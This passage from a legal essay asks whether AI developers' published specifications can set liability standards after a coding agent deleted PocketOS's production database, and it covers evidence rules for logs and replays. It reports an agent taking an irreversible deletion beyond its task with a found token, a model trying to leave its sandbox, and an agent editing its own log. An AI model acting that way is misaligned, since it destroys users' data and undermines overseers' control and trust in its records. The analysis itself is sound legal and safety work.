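For cases its guidance doesn't settle, Anthropic also suggests that Claude ask what "a highly ethical, conscientious, and effective professional" would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. In a specific role, such as coding, Claude should meet the standards of an exemplary member of that profession. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" in the new edition includes following relevant professional norms.

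So the developer's rules still rely on a human comparator. A claimant who relies on the constitution may still need an engineer to explain what an exemplary engineer would do with a token found in an unrelated file. This standard is also higher than the *Bolam* test, which a merely responsible engineer would pass.

Claimants can also use the adjustment for differences. Anthropic's list of differences includes scale and the fact that every copy of a model has the same weights, so its mistakes repeat and add up. Anthropic also says that Claude often can't verify what it is told or gather more information, so it may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. A developer that has published this will struggle to argue that a court should excuse its agent for any error a human engineer might have made.

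### The PocketOS deletion, clause by clause

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so its developer's rules were in the constitution Anthropic had published three months earlier. OpenAI's Model Spec is useful only for comparison, and the 2025 edition is the fairer one to use because the current edition didn't exist when the deletion happened. OpenAI also tells its models to follow only the edition they were trained on.

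| Question | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's 2025 edition | Result for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the deletion part of the task? | Stay within what people asked for and authorised | Keep strictly to the agreed scope | Broken, unless the original instruction was broader than Crane reports |
| Could the agent use a token it had found? | Handle tools and access responsibly | Treat wider access to systems as a side effect to minimise | Probably broken, but neither text deals with found passwords |
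| Did it take enough care before an irreversible step? | Take special caution, and consider pausing for a person | Prefer reversible steps, and consider a backup or trial run | Broken under both |
| Did it respond properly to the credential problem? | Report the problem instead of evading a safeguard | Ask before going beyond the scope | Depends on whether the mismatch was a safeguard or a bug |
| Did it obey the project's rules? | Follow legitimate instructions from businesses and users | Follow all applicable instructions | Broken, if the rules were still in the text the model could read |

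The third row gives a claimant the strongest argument. Anthropic's call for caution covers *potentially* destructive actions, so it applied even if the agent didn't know that the volume held live data. The agent hadn't checked the contents, which could have been valuable. Anthropic also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own initiative if the people it works for would forbid them when asked, and it is hard to imagine PocketOS approving this one.

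It is harder to judge whether the agent broke the rules by using the token. Programmers often leave credentials in project files so that their tools can use them. OpenAI prohibits its models from acquiring credentials as a goal in itself but allows it when it serves the task, and the PocketOS agent would presumably have said that it was serving the task. An exemplary engineer would probably ask before using a token meant for something else, but that conclusion depends more on professional practice than on either text.

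The reversibility rule also doesn't cover an agent that wrongly believes a step can be undone. An agent that had read about Railway's 48-hour delay for dashboard deletions and assumed it also applied to the API would have misunderstood Railway rather than ignored a rule about irreversible steps. Its log would record whether it had read about the delay.

To prevent hindsight from influencing which clause is applied, an investigator could show reviewers the log up to just before the deletion, mixed with logs of tasks that ended well, and ask which actions the constitution permits next. If the reviewers say it doesn't permit the PocketOS deletion, without knowing the outcome, the finding that the agent broke the rules is much stronger.

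### How well models follow their specifications

A single broken rule may be a rare lapse or a typical one. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. They used each developer's own model to judge whether answers followed that developer's rules. By this measure, Anthropic's model followed its developer's rules 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent.

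The researchers picked prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often misconduct occurs in ordinary use. Many of the rules concerned tone, such as how briefly to refuse. The documents were also older; Anthropic's was its 2023 constitution.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that split Anthropic's current kind of constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Spec into 197. An AI auditor then tried to get seven models to break the rules over many turns of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0 percent. In an early version of the audit, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 2.9 percent.

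Anthropic could fairly cite that figure as general evidence of careful training, but it is weak evidence about deletions. PulseAugur's *AI models show improved adherence to behavioral constitutions* lists irreversible actions by agents among the failures that remained. The same Opus 4.6 also tried to leave its sandbox in 56 percent of runs in Anthropic's coding scenarios. A model can follow nearly all of a long document and still break the one clause that matters in a lawsuit, so the claimant should ask for results on that clause.

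Developers now measure how well their models follow their own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for how well its models follow the Spec. Anthropic's equivalent, described in *Constitutional Adherence*, covers 40 areas where following the constitution means acting differently from a generally well-behaved model. It scores each conversation from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, with 0 for competent but unremarkable behaviour. A conversation that doesn't test the rule also scores 0, so the test is more useful to a developer trying to improve a model than to a court deciding whether a model fell short.

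Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish how they make models follow their specifications and how well they succeed. This would help deployers as much as claimants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that a business can currently find out how well a model follows OpenAI's Model Spec only by using the model.

### How often graders disagree

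Somebody also has to decide what a rule requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as following an instruction and protecting a business. They gave samples to five OpenAI models. Three AI graders, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged each response against the full Spec.

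Any two graders agreed about 70 percent of the time. That sounds respectable, but graders who guessed would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The three graders' chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. Their observed agreement was 0.70, which implies that chance alone would produce about 0.48. They therefore achieved about 0.22 of the possible 0.52 above chance.

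The graders' disagreement has a large effect on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues looked at requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, and counted how often all five models gave responses that broke the Spec or were ambiguous. This happened in 9.7 percent of cases when judged by majority vote, and in 49.4 percent when one grader's objection was enough. Two honest experts could therefore agree on what the models did and still report rates that differ by a factor of five.

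Graders can also follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm once told models to give general safety advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR might have saved the person. In a deletion case, a grader could make the opposite error and pass an agent that asks "Shall I fix the credentials?" and then deletes a volume. The agent asked for confirmation but didn't say that it would delete anything.

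*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies from American law. Graders can apply agreed principles of interpretation, as judges do with statutes, and drafters can keep rewriting rules that produce inconsistent judgments. Both showed some promise in the paper's experiments. For a single incident, it would be simpler to have several people grade the disputed step separately and report how far they agreed. The PocketOS deletion is probably an easier case than most of these requests, which were designed to set two good aims against each other.

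### Breaking your own rules in American negligence law

American courts have considered companies' internal rules for over a century, mostly in cases about railways, shops and hospitals. They generally treat breaking such a rule as evidence of negligence but not proof, because a defendant's own rules don't set the legal standard of care.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area. The trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's manuals tended to show what the company regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set rules stricter than ordinary care requires. New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

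Claude's constitution is an awkward basis for a lawsuit because Anthropic uses it to ask Claude to act as an exemplary professional would, which is more than ordinary care. Anthropic's lawyers could cite *Gilson* to argue that falling short of that standard is not evidence of negligence. This argument works for some clauses but not for the one about destructive actions, because an ordinary engineer would also pause before deleting an unidentified volume.

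Another difference from the manual cases is that Wal-Mart was responsible for the employees who broke its rules. If courts don't treat an agent as an employee, the model's breach of the constitution is not automatically Anthropic's. The claimant still has to show that Anthropic was careless in training, testing or releasing the model. The specification can help prove this, because it shows that the developer had identified a precaution and thought it practical. It can also show that the developer foresaw the harm. One known risk OpenAI describes is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". After publishing that, it would be hard for OpenAI to claim that nobody expected an agent to delete too much.

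OpenAI also admits in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and KIberblick found the same caveat in the October 2026 edition. A defendant could cite this as a warning, much as OpenAI cited ChatGPT's warnings against Walters. A claimant could cite it as proof that OpenAI knew its models would sometimes break the rules and should have added a safeguard that didn't depend on the model following them. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the injured person never saw the warning.

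### When a published promise binds

Contract and consumer law can give a specification more force than negligence law does. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller of goods creates an express warranty by making a promise or factual statement about them that becomes part of "the basis of the bargain". This applies even if the seller was careful and never used the word "warranty", but mere opinion or praise does not create a warranty.

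A claim based on a specification would face several difficulties. Access to an AI model over the internet looks more like a service than goods, and courts have not treated software consistently. The buyer's contract may disclaim warranties and state that it contains the whole agreement, which can exclude promises made on a website. PocketOS's contract was also presumably with Cursor, not Anthropic. Most of the language is aspirational. Guo and Wolfe call the Spec "a north star", and a document written mainly for Claude is hard to read as a promise to customers.

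OpenAI makes a firmer commitment when it writes that it is "committed to" a short list of principles, including safeguarding people's privacy. That reads as a statement about the company's conduct rather than a goal for the model, as "the assistant should" does. A plain advertising statement, such as "our agent always asks before deleting anything", would be firmer still. Crane complained of "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it", and for a customer like PocketOS, the marketing is likely to be a better basis for a claim than the specification.

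Deceptive-practices law doesn't require a contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which the Commission defines as statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a company that hosted personal websites, of misrepresenting how it used people's information, and it has since brought many cases over broken privacy policies. It could treat an AI developer's specification the same way. Injured people can't sue under the federal Act, but many states have similar laws that allow private claims.

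One bad deletion wouldn't falsify a company's statement that "we train our models to ask first", but the statement is deceptive if the company knew that its models usually didn't ask. The key evidence is therefore the company's internal scores for how often its models follow the rule. This gives developers a reason to publish poor scores along with the rules, but unfortunately also a reason not to measure how often their models comply.

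### Does this yardstick reward vague rules?

An agent can clearly break a rule such as "never delete data without confirmation", but hardly anything counts as a breach of "act sensibly". A court that judged agents only by their developers' rules would therefore favour the developer that promised least. Zhang and colleagues found very different responses to the same request that all passed as compliant, and OpenAI has since replaced most of its detailed style guidance with broader values. OpenAI has good reasons for this, since more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but the change also makes some breaches harder to identify.

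A legal minimum for developers' rules would help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. But it leaves most of the framework's content to the developer and doesn't cover losses like PocketOS's. To be useful, a minimum would have to be specific. For instance, it could require agents to get approval before irreversibly deleting data they did not create.

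Comparing developers' documents would expose weak ones. If OpenAI tells its models to consider a backup before an irreversible step and a rival doesn't, the rival has to explain the omission. Ahmed and colleagues tested models against both their own developers' rules and those of other developers. But few developers have published rules detailed enough to compare. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, they considered OpenAI's specification the only detailed one available.

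Market pressure is the weakest reply. Large businesses can demand specific behaviour in their contracts, but a small company is unlikely to read 84 pages before choosing a coding tool, and the rental firms didn't choose one. Lawfare found it unclear what Claude's constitution means for the average person.

Ordinary negligence law already limits a developer's incentive to write lax rules. A company's rules don't set the standard of care, so following a lax one is no defence, just as following trade custom didn't excuse the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. When a specification forms part of a contract, American courts can also interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which discourages vague drafting. Developers may still avoid writing strict rules for fear of breaking them. Under *Gilson*, courts disregard rules that go beyond reasonable care, which reduces that risk but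 also makes the most ambitious promises the least useful to claimants.

### The deployer's instructions and permissions

PocketOS's project rules came from the deployer, so whether the agent broke them is a separate question from whether it broke the constitution. But both developers tell their models to follow deployers' instructions within limits, so an agent that breaks a deployer's rule usually breaks its developer's specification too.

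That doesn't always make the developer responsible. The tool's maker decides how to present the project's rules to the model and whether to keep them during compaction. If Cursor's software had dropped the rules before the deletion, Cursor would be at fault, because Opus 4.6 could not follow an instruction it no longer had. If the rules were still there and the model didn't follow them, the evidence points to Anthropic's training. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the exact text the model received before its last command.

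Written rules also differ from permissions, which determine what the agent is able to do. PocketOS's rules prohibited destructive commands, but its token allowed them. Not knowing this may excuse choosing the wrong token, but the rule still couldn't block the commands. The replays of Mythos 5 showed that a written instruction can lose much of its effect within a few turns. A token without permission to run destructive commands would have blocked them however the agent reasoned, if Railway offered one.

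A deployer can also cause harm through instructions the agent follows. Suppose PocketOS had told the agent to delete any volume that blocked its work, without asking. The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec lets a user explicitly relax the rule on side effects, so a GPT model that obeyed might have broken no rule, and the carelessness would be PocketOS's. Anthropic would find it harder to argue this about Claude if Claude had seen signs that the volume held strangers' bookings, because under Anthropic's constitution Claude should also weigh harm to people who never gave it an instruction.

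## Would a court admit the logs and the replays?

An investigator can use any evidence that seems sound, but a judge or jury may consider only what the rules of evidence admit. US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. Suppose PocketOS sues the company behind Cursor in federal court and offers Cursor's log of the session that ended in the deletion, along with an expert's replay of that session. In the replay, the agent deleted the volume in 30 of 40 unedited runs, but in only 6 of 40 after the expert edited the log to mention live customer records (these figures are invented for this example).

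### Relevance and authenticity

The log and the replay easily meet Rule 401's test for relevance, because each makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. But Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or unfairly prejudicing it substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Rule 403 gives a good objection to the list of broken rules that the agent wrote when Crane questioned it afterwards, because the list is weak evidence and jurors may well mistake it for a confession.

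PocketOS must also show that the log is authentic. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what PocketOS says it is. For computer records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets PocketOS meet this standard by describing the system that made them and showing that it produces accurate results. A Cursor engineer could explain how the software saves each command and reply. Since December 2017, parties have been able to replace that testimony with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of digital files, which experts usually verify by comparing hash values. PocketOS must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object.

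A certificate proves where the log came from, not that its contents are true. It would also be weaker evidence if the agent could edit its own record, as Mythos 5 did. Under the current rule, a judge would probably still let the jury see such a log once an engineer had vouched for it. A matching entry from Railway's servers, which the agent didn't write, would support the log much better than the certificate would.

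The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts amendments, has considered a stricter test for evidence alleged to be fake. Its chair, Furman (2026), sets out draft Rule 901(c) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence for a jury to find that it did. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as video, so it would apply to a log alleged to have been doctored with generative AI.

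The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. In October, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that the problem could grow. A log is plain text, which is easier to fake than a video and contains fewer signs of forgery for an expert to find.

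### Can a machine's output be hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, so federal courts have held that purely machine-made output isn't hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though it would have been if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court recognised that machines malfunction and people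 tamper with them, but said the rules on authentication deal with those problems.

An agent's commands and the servers' replies fit that reasoning well. The chain of thought fits it less well because it contains reasons and excuses, as a witness's testimony does. Rule 801, read literally, still doesn't cover it, because no person made the assertion. Furman's report also concludes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, but on the grounds that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Investigators can question a copy of the model loaded with the log, but this is a poor substitute, because when Anthropic did it the answers changed with the wording and timing of the questions.

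PocketOS could get most of the agent's chain of thought admitted even if a judge treated the agent as a person under the hearsay rule. Suppose the agent had written that the volume held only test data. PocketOS would offer that sentence to show what the agent had concluded. The hearsay rule would cover the sentence only if PocketOS offered it to prove that the volume did hold only test data.

The literal reading is more worrying when the defendant offers the evidence. An employee's later explanation of an accident is usually hearsay when the employer offers it in its own defence, so the employee has to testify and face questions. An agent's explanation would escape that rule, even though models may learn to give reasons that people find acceptable. A judge could still exclude it under Rule 403. And if a defendant offers only the part of a log in which the agent called its surroundings simulated,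 Rule 106 lets the claimant insist that the jury also see the tool results that suggested they were real.

People write parts of the log too. An instruction such as "fix the staging environment" isn't an assertion of fact, so it isn't hearsay. An employee's note that customer data had moved to a particular volume would be hearsay if PocketOS offered it to prove that the data was there. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. Routine support tickets should qualify.

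Reports that a company writes after an accident often fall outside the business records exception to the hearsay rule. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its driver's statement, made two days after a crossing accident, because the railway's business was running trains, not litigating. By the same logic, a developer could have trouble using its own incident report in its defence. A claimant could use the same report against the developer, because Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements from the hearsay rule.

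### Would a replay pass the test for expert evidence?

Jurors can read a log, but they need an expert to explain what a replay means. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier stage of the morning-sickness drug case, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate, the standards that control it, peer review, and general acceptance among specialists.

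Anyone with the log, the model and the settings can repeat a replay, which helps when a court considers whether the method can be tested. But repeating it only shows that the result is stable. To find out whether replays predict real behaviour, an expert would have to run them on past decisions whose outcomes are known.

Suppose Cursor has logs of 200 occasions when its agent was about to repair a fault. The expert replays each from just before the decision, and the agent issues a destructive command in 20 percent of the replays on average. If the replays are accurate, about 200 × 0.2 = 40 of the real occasions should have ended in a destructive command. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 5.7, so chance alone would usually keep the real count between 29 and 51. A real count of 38 would support the method, while a count of 70 would show that the replays made the agent look much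 safer than it was. This check would give the judge something close to the error rate that *Daubert* mentions.

Replays are weaker on standards and acceptance. The studies by Anthropic and the UK institute are recent, and there seems to be no agreed protocol for an expert to cite. The simulated tools are even easier to challenge. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. If an AI model invented Railway's replies, the defence would argue that the expert had studied the agent's behaviour in a made-up environment. An expert could largely avoid this objection by renting a real Railway volume, filling it with dummy data and running the replay against the real servers. That is practical for a deletion that took one command, but not for an attack that lasted hundreds of steps across other people's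 systems.

The judge should also be reluctant to admit a result that Cursor's expert got from a model version PocketOS's expert cannot run. If PocketOS could test only the public version, its own result might not reflect how the model behaved in April, because the settings might have changed since then.

A careful replay would have a reasonable chance of being admitted if the expert made only a modest claim. "The added line sharply reduced deletions under the same conditions" is much easier to defend than "this agent deletes the wrong thing 75 percent of the time". If the judge admits the replay, the other side can still challenge it in front of the jury.

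### How courts treat crash simulations

American judges have dealt with computer simulations of what might have happened for about fifty years. In *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), Singer had bought the rights to an anti-skid device for cars from a company, then gave up trying to perfect it. The company's experts relied partly on a computer simulation to say that Singer could have succeeded. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the judgment against Singer, although it thought the lawyers should have arranged to exchange the simulation's underlying data and theorems before trial. A dissenting judge refused to treat a computer's product as "the equivalent of Holy Writ".

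Courts also distinguish simulations from animations. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let prosecutors show jurors a computer animation of a killing because it only illustrated what the experts had told them. A simulation calculates an outcome that no witness supplied, so its method has to be reliable. A video of one replay, played to help jurors follow the expert, would be closer to an animation, and the count of 30 deletions in 40 runs closer to a simulation. Lawyers should be wary of the video, because jurors who watch the agent delete a database may forget that it didn't do so in ten of the 40 runs.

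When a party offers an experiment as a re-creation of the event, courts generally require conditions substantially similar to the original ones. A crash reconstruction uses well-tested physics but often has to assume how a driver would have reacted, as Waymo's NIEON model does, so opposing lawyers will challenge that assumption. In an agent case, they will challenge the simulated servers instead, because a replay can use the same model that caused the loss, but whoever runs it often has to simulate the surroundings.

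### The unfinished Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so a party might get around it by having a technician with no relevant expertise print out an AI system's conclusion. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to prevent this. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Under the published text, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a witness's testimony to the same conclusion would have had to meet them. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

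Furman's report counts 59 written comments by the deadline. Only 3 supported the rule as drafted, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Commenters had several objections:

- The rule was premature. One witness, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), had found no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Federal public defenders replied that such evidence was already reaching their clients' cases.
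- "Machine-generated" was too broad and "simple scientific instruments" too vague.
- The rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence, and others feared that it would give parties a way to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.
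- AI evidence needed its own requirements instead of those for human experts. The committee's adviser replied that the same AI output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The Justice Department said it preferred no rule.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707, but did not abandon it. Members preferred a redraft that refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to show the judge that the AI output is reliable, but would allow other proof, such as validation studies, in exceptional circumstances. The committee chose to consult specialists before seeking comments again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026),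 any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). It planned a symposium that month on whether either AI rule was necessary. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to ask whether the other side could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The project's prospects look poor; Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

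The redraft would have covered less agent evidence than its title suggests:

| Evidence | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|
| Log entries showing a command and the server's reply | No, because a witness would not need expertise to report them |
| A chain of thought, offered to show what the agent wrote before acting | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The agent's diagnosis of a fault, offered as correct | Yes, if no expert supports it |
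| Replay results from the expert who ran them | No, because Rule 702 already applies |
| Replay results from an employee who cannot explain the method | Yes |
| Five chatbots' opinions on what a reasonable agent would have done | Yes, if no expert presents them |

Judges applying Rule 702 can still draw on the redraft's explanatory note, which suggests considering what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access. Under the note, a court should usually reject output from a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show a low error rate. That exception matters for replays because an expert can count how often a model sends a particular command, even though nobody can fully explain why it does.

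### Does a safer successor count as evidence?

Rule 407 may keep a claimant from showing the jury that the developer's next model stops and asks. If someone takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, a claimant can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of supplying evidence against themselves.

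Under Rule 407, a claimant suing Railway couldn't use its decision to add a 48-hour delay to API deletions to prove that Railway had been careless in April. But the rule allows evidence of later measures for other purposes, including to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If Railway told the jury that delaying API deletions was impractical, the claimant could answer that Railway now does it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question also don't apply the rule to measures taken by non-defendants, so PocketOS could probably mention Railway's change in a lawsuit against Cursor alone.

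Whether a court would admit evidence of a successor model depends mostly on the model's release date. Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, so it wouldn't exclude a safer model that Anthropic had released before 24 April 2026. It probably would exclude a later Anthropic model offered to prove that Opus 4.6 was defective. A replay that put the later model into the PocketOS log would most likely face the same objection, because it would be meant to show the improvement. If Anthropic argued that nobody could have trained such a capable model to be more cautious, a court could admit the later model to show that this was feasible. Anthropic's lawyers could avoid this by conceding that a safer design was possible, but that concession would help the claimant.

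Rule 407 doesn't affect replays of the original model with changed facts, since those aren't improvements. Many federal courts have also refused to apply the rule to investigations after an accident, as opposed to the changes that follow, so it would give little protection to Anthropic's published analysis of its models' recklessness. State rules can differ. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's equivalent didn't apply to strict product liability claims.

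### Getting the log and the model

In federal civil cases, each side can use discovery to demand material from the other that is relevant and proportionate to the case. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party test or sample electronic information as well as copy it, so PocketOS could argue that it should be allowed to run the model, not just read about it. PocketOS could subpoena Railway and Anthropic even if it sued only Cursor.

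Developers will object that their models and system prompts are trade secrets. American courts usually allow access to such material but restrict who can see it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the makers of a DNA-analysis program to let a murder defendant's experts inspect its source code under a protective order. Experts would learn little about an AI agent from its source code, because the agent's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers. They would learn more from supervised use of the model on the developer's own computers, which would also reveal less to a competitor.

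Replays also make it easy to hide bad results. A defendant's lawyers could hire a consultant to try ten replay designs, then have a different expert run and present only the most favorable one. Federal rules require a testifying expert to disclose the data they considered, but largely protect the work of consultants who don't testify from disclosure. The judge could reduce this problem by having both sides agree in advance on the edits, the starting point and the number of runs.

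Logs contain other people's information too, such as the rental firms' bookings. But a claimant who wants one agent's log for one afternoon is asking for far less than a court has ordered OpenAI to hand over. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against the company, a federal magistrate judge ordered it in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. That continuing duty ended in September. In November, she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite its privacy objections.

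Evidence is most likely to disappear in the first few days. A party must preserve relevant information once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Cursor could probably foresee one by the time Crane posted publicly. PocketOS had the same duty, because its own customers might sue it. Both would have needed to stop automatic deletion and copy their settings before changing them. Anthropic should also have kept the model version if it could foresee a claim against itself.

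Rule 37(e) of the civil rules applies when a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If nothing can replace the information and the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may tell jurors to presume the information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. U.S. Courts (2026) reports that the committee on civil rules has dropped a proposal about "algorithmic spoliation" from its agenda, so no special rule for evidence lost that way is coming soon.

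Rule 37(e) covers lost data, so it doesn't apply if the software never stored the model's chain of thought. A defendant also can't fairly say that a replay substitutes for the missing reasoning, because the model would generate new reasons each time.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla*, tried in a Florida federal court in 2025, shows that a case can depend heavily on one file. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

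Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of crash data and deleted its own copy. When the claimants' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said for years that it couldn't find it. An outside specialist then recovered traces from the car's computer showing that the car had uploaded the data, and Tesla found the file on its servers. The company blamed mistakes and denied hiding anything. The claimants used the data as evidence of what the car had detected before the impact.

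In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33 percent responsible, which made its share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors had heard how Tesla handled the data, and Tesla later complained that this evidence was irrelevant and prejudicial. Nobody can tell how much the evidence influenced the verdict, since the jury also heard much about Autopilot's design and marketing.

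The claimants found the file because they had the car. The victim of a coding agent may have no equivalent, since the agent runs on other companies' computers. PocketOS would at least have its own files and possibly a copy of the session on a developer's laptop. It should get an expert to copy the laptop's contents before anyone uses it again.

### The European Union's presumptions

The new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence more firmly than Rule 37(e). Suppose an agent deletes someone's family photographs and the person sues its developer in an EU country. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present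 the evidence in a form people can understand, which would be useful for a log thousands of lines long.

If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who has to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

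The developer can rebut each presumption, and a replay might be its best way to do so. It could try to show that something the user had installed would have made the agent delete the photographs, whatever the developer had done. The court would then have to insist that the claimant's expert be able to run the model too. The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the log on a normal schedule before anyone complained, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The presumption for complex cases may help the claimant there.

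### English courts after the Post Office cases

An English civil court would probably admit both the log and the replay, and the parties would argue about how much they prove. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 largely abolished the ban on hearsay in civil cases, and a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. Expert evidence needs the court's permission, but English law has no direct equivalent of the *Daubert* factors.

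The Post Office convictions in England show the danger of admitting computer records with too little scrutiny. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence of shortfalls reported by Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found serious disclosure failures by the Post Office, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

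Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Since Parliament repealed that requirement, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Horizon defendants had no access to the system's error records, so they had little chance of producing such evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases.

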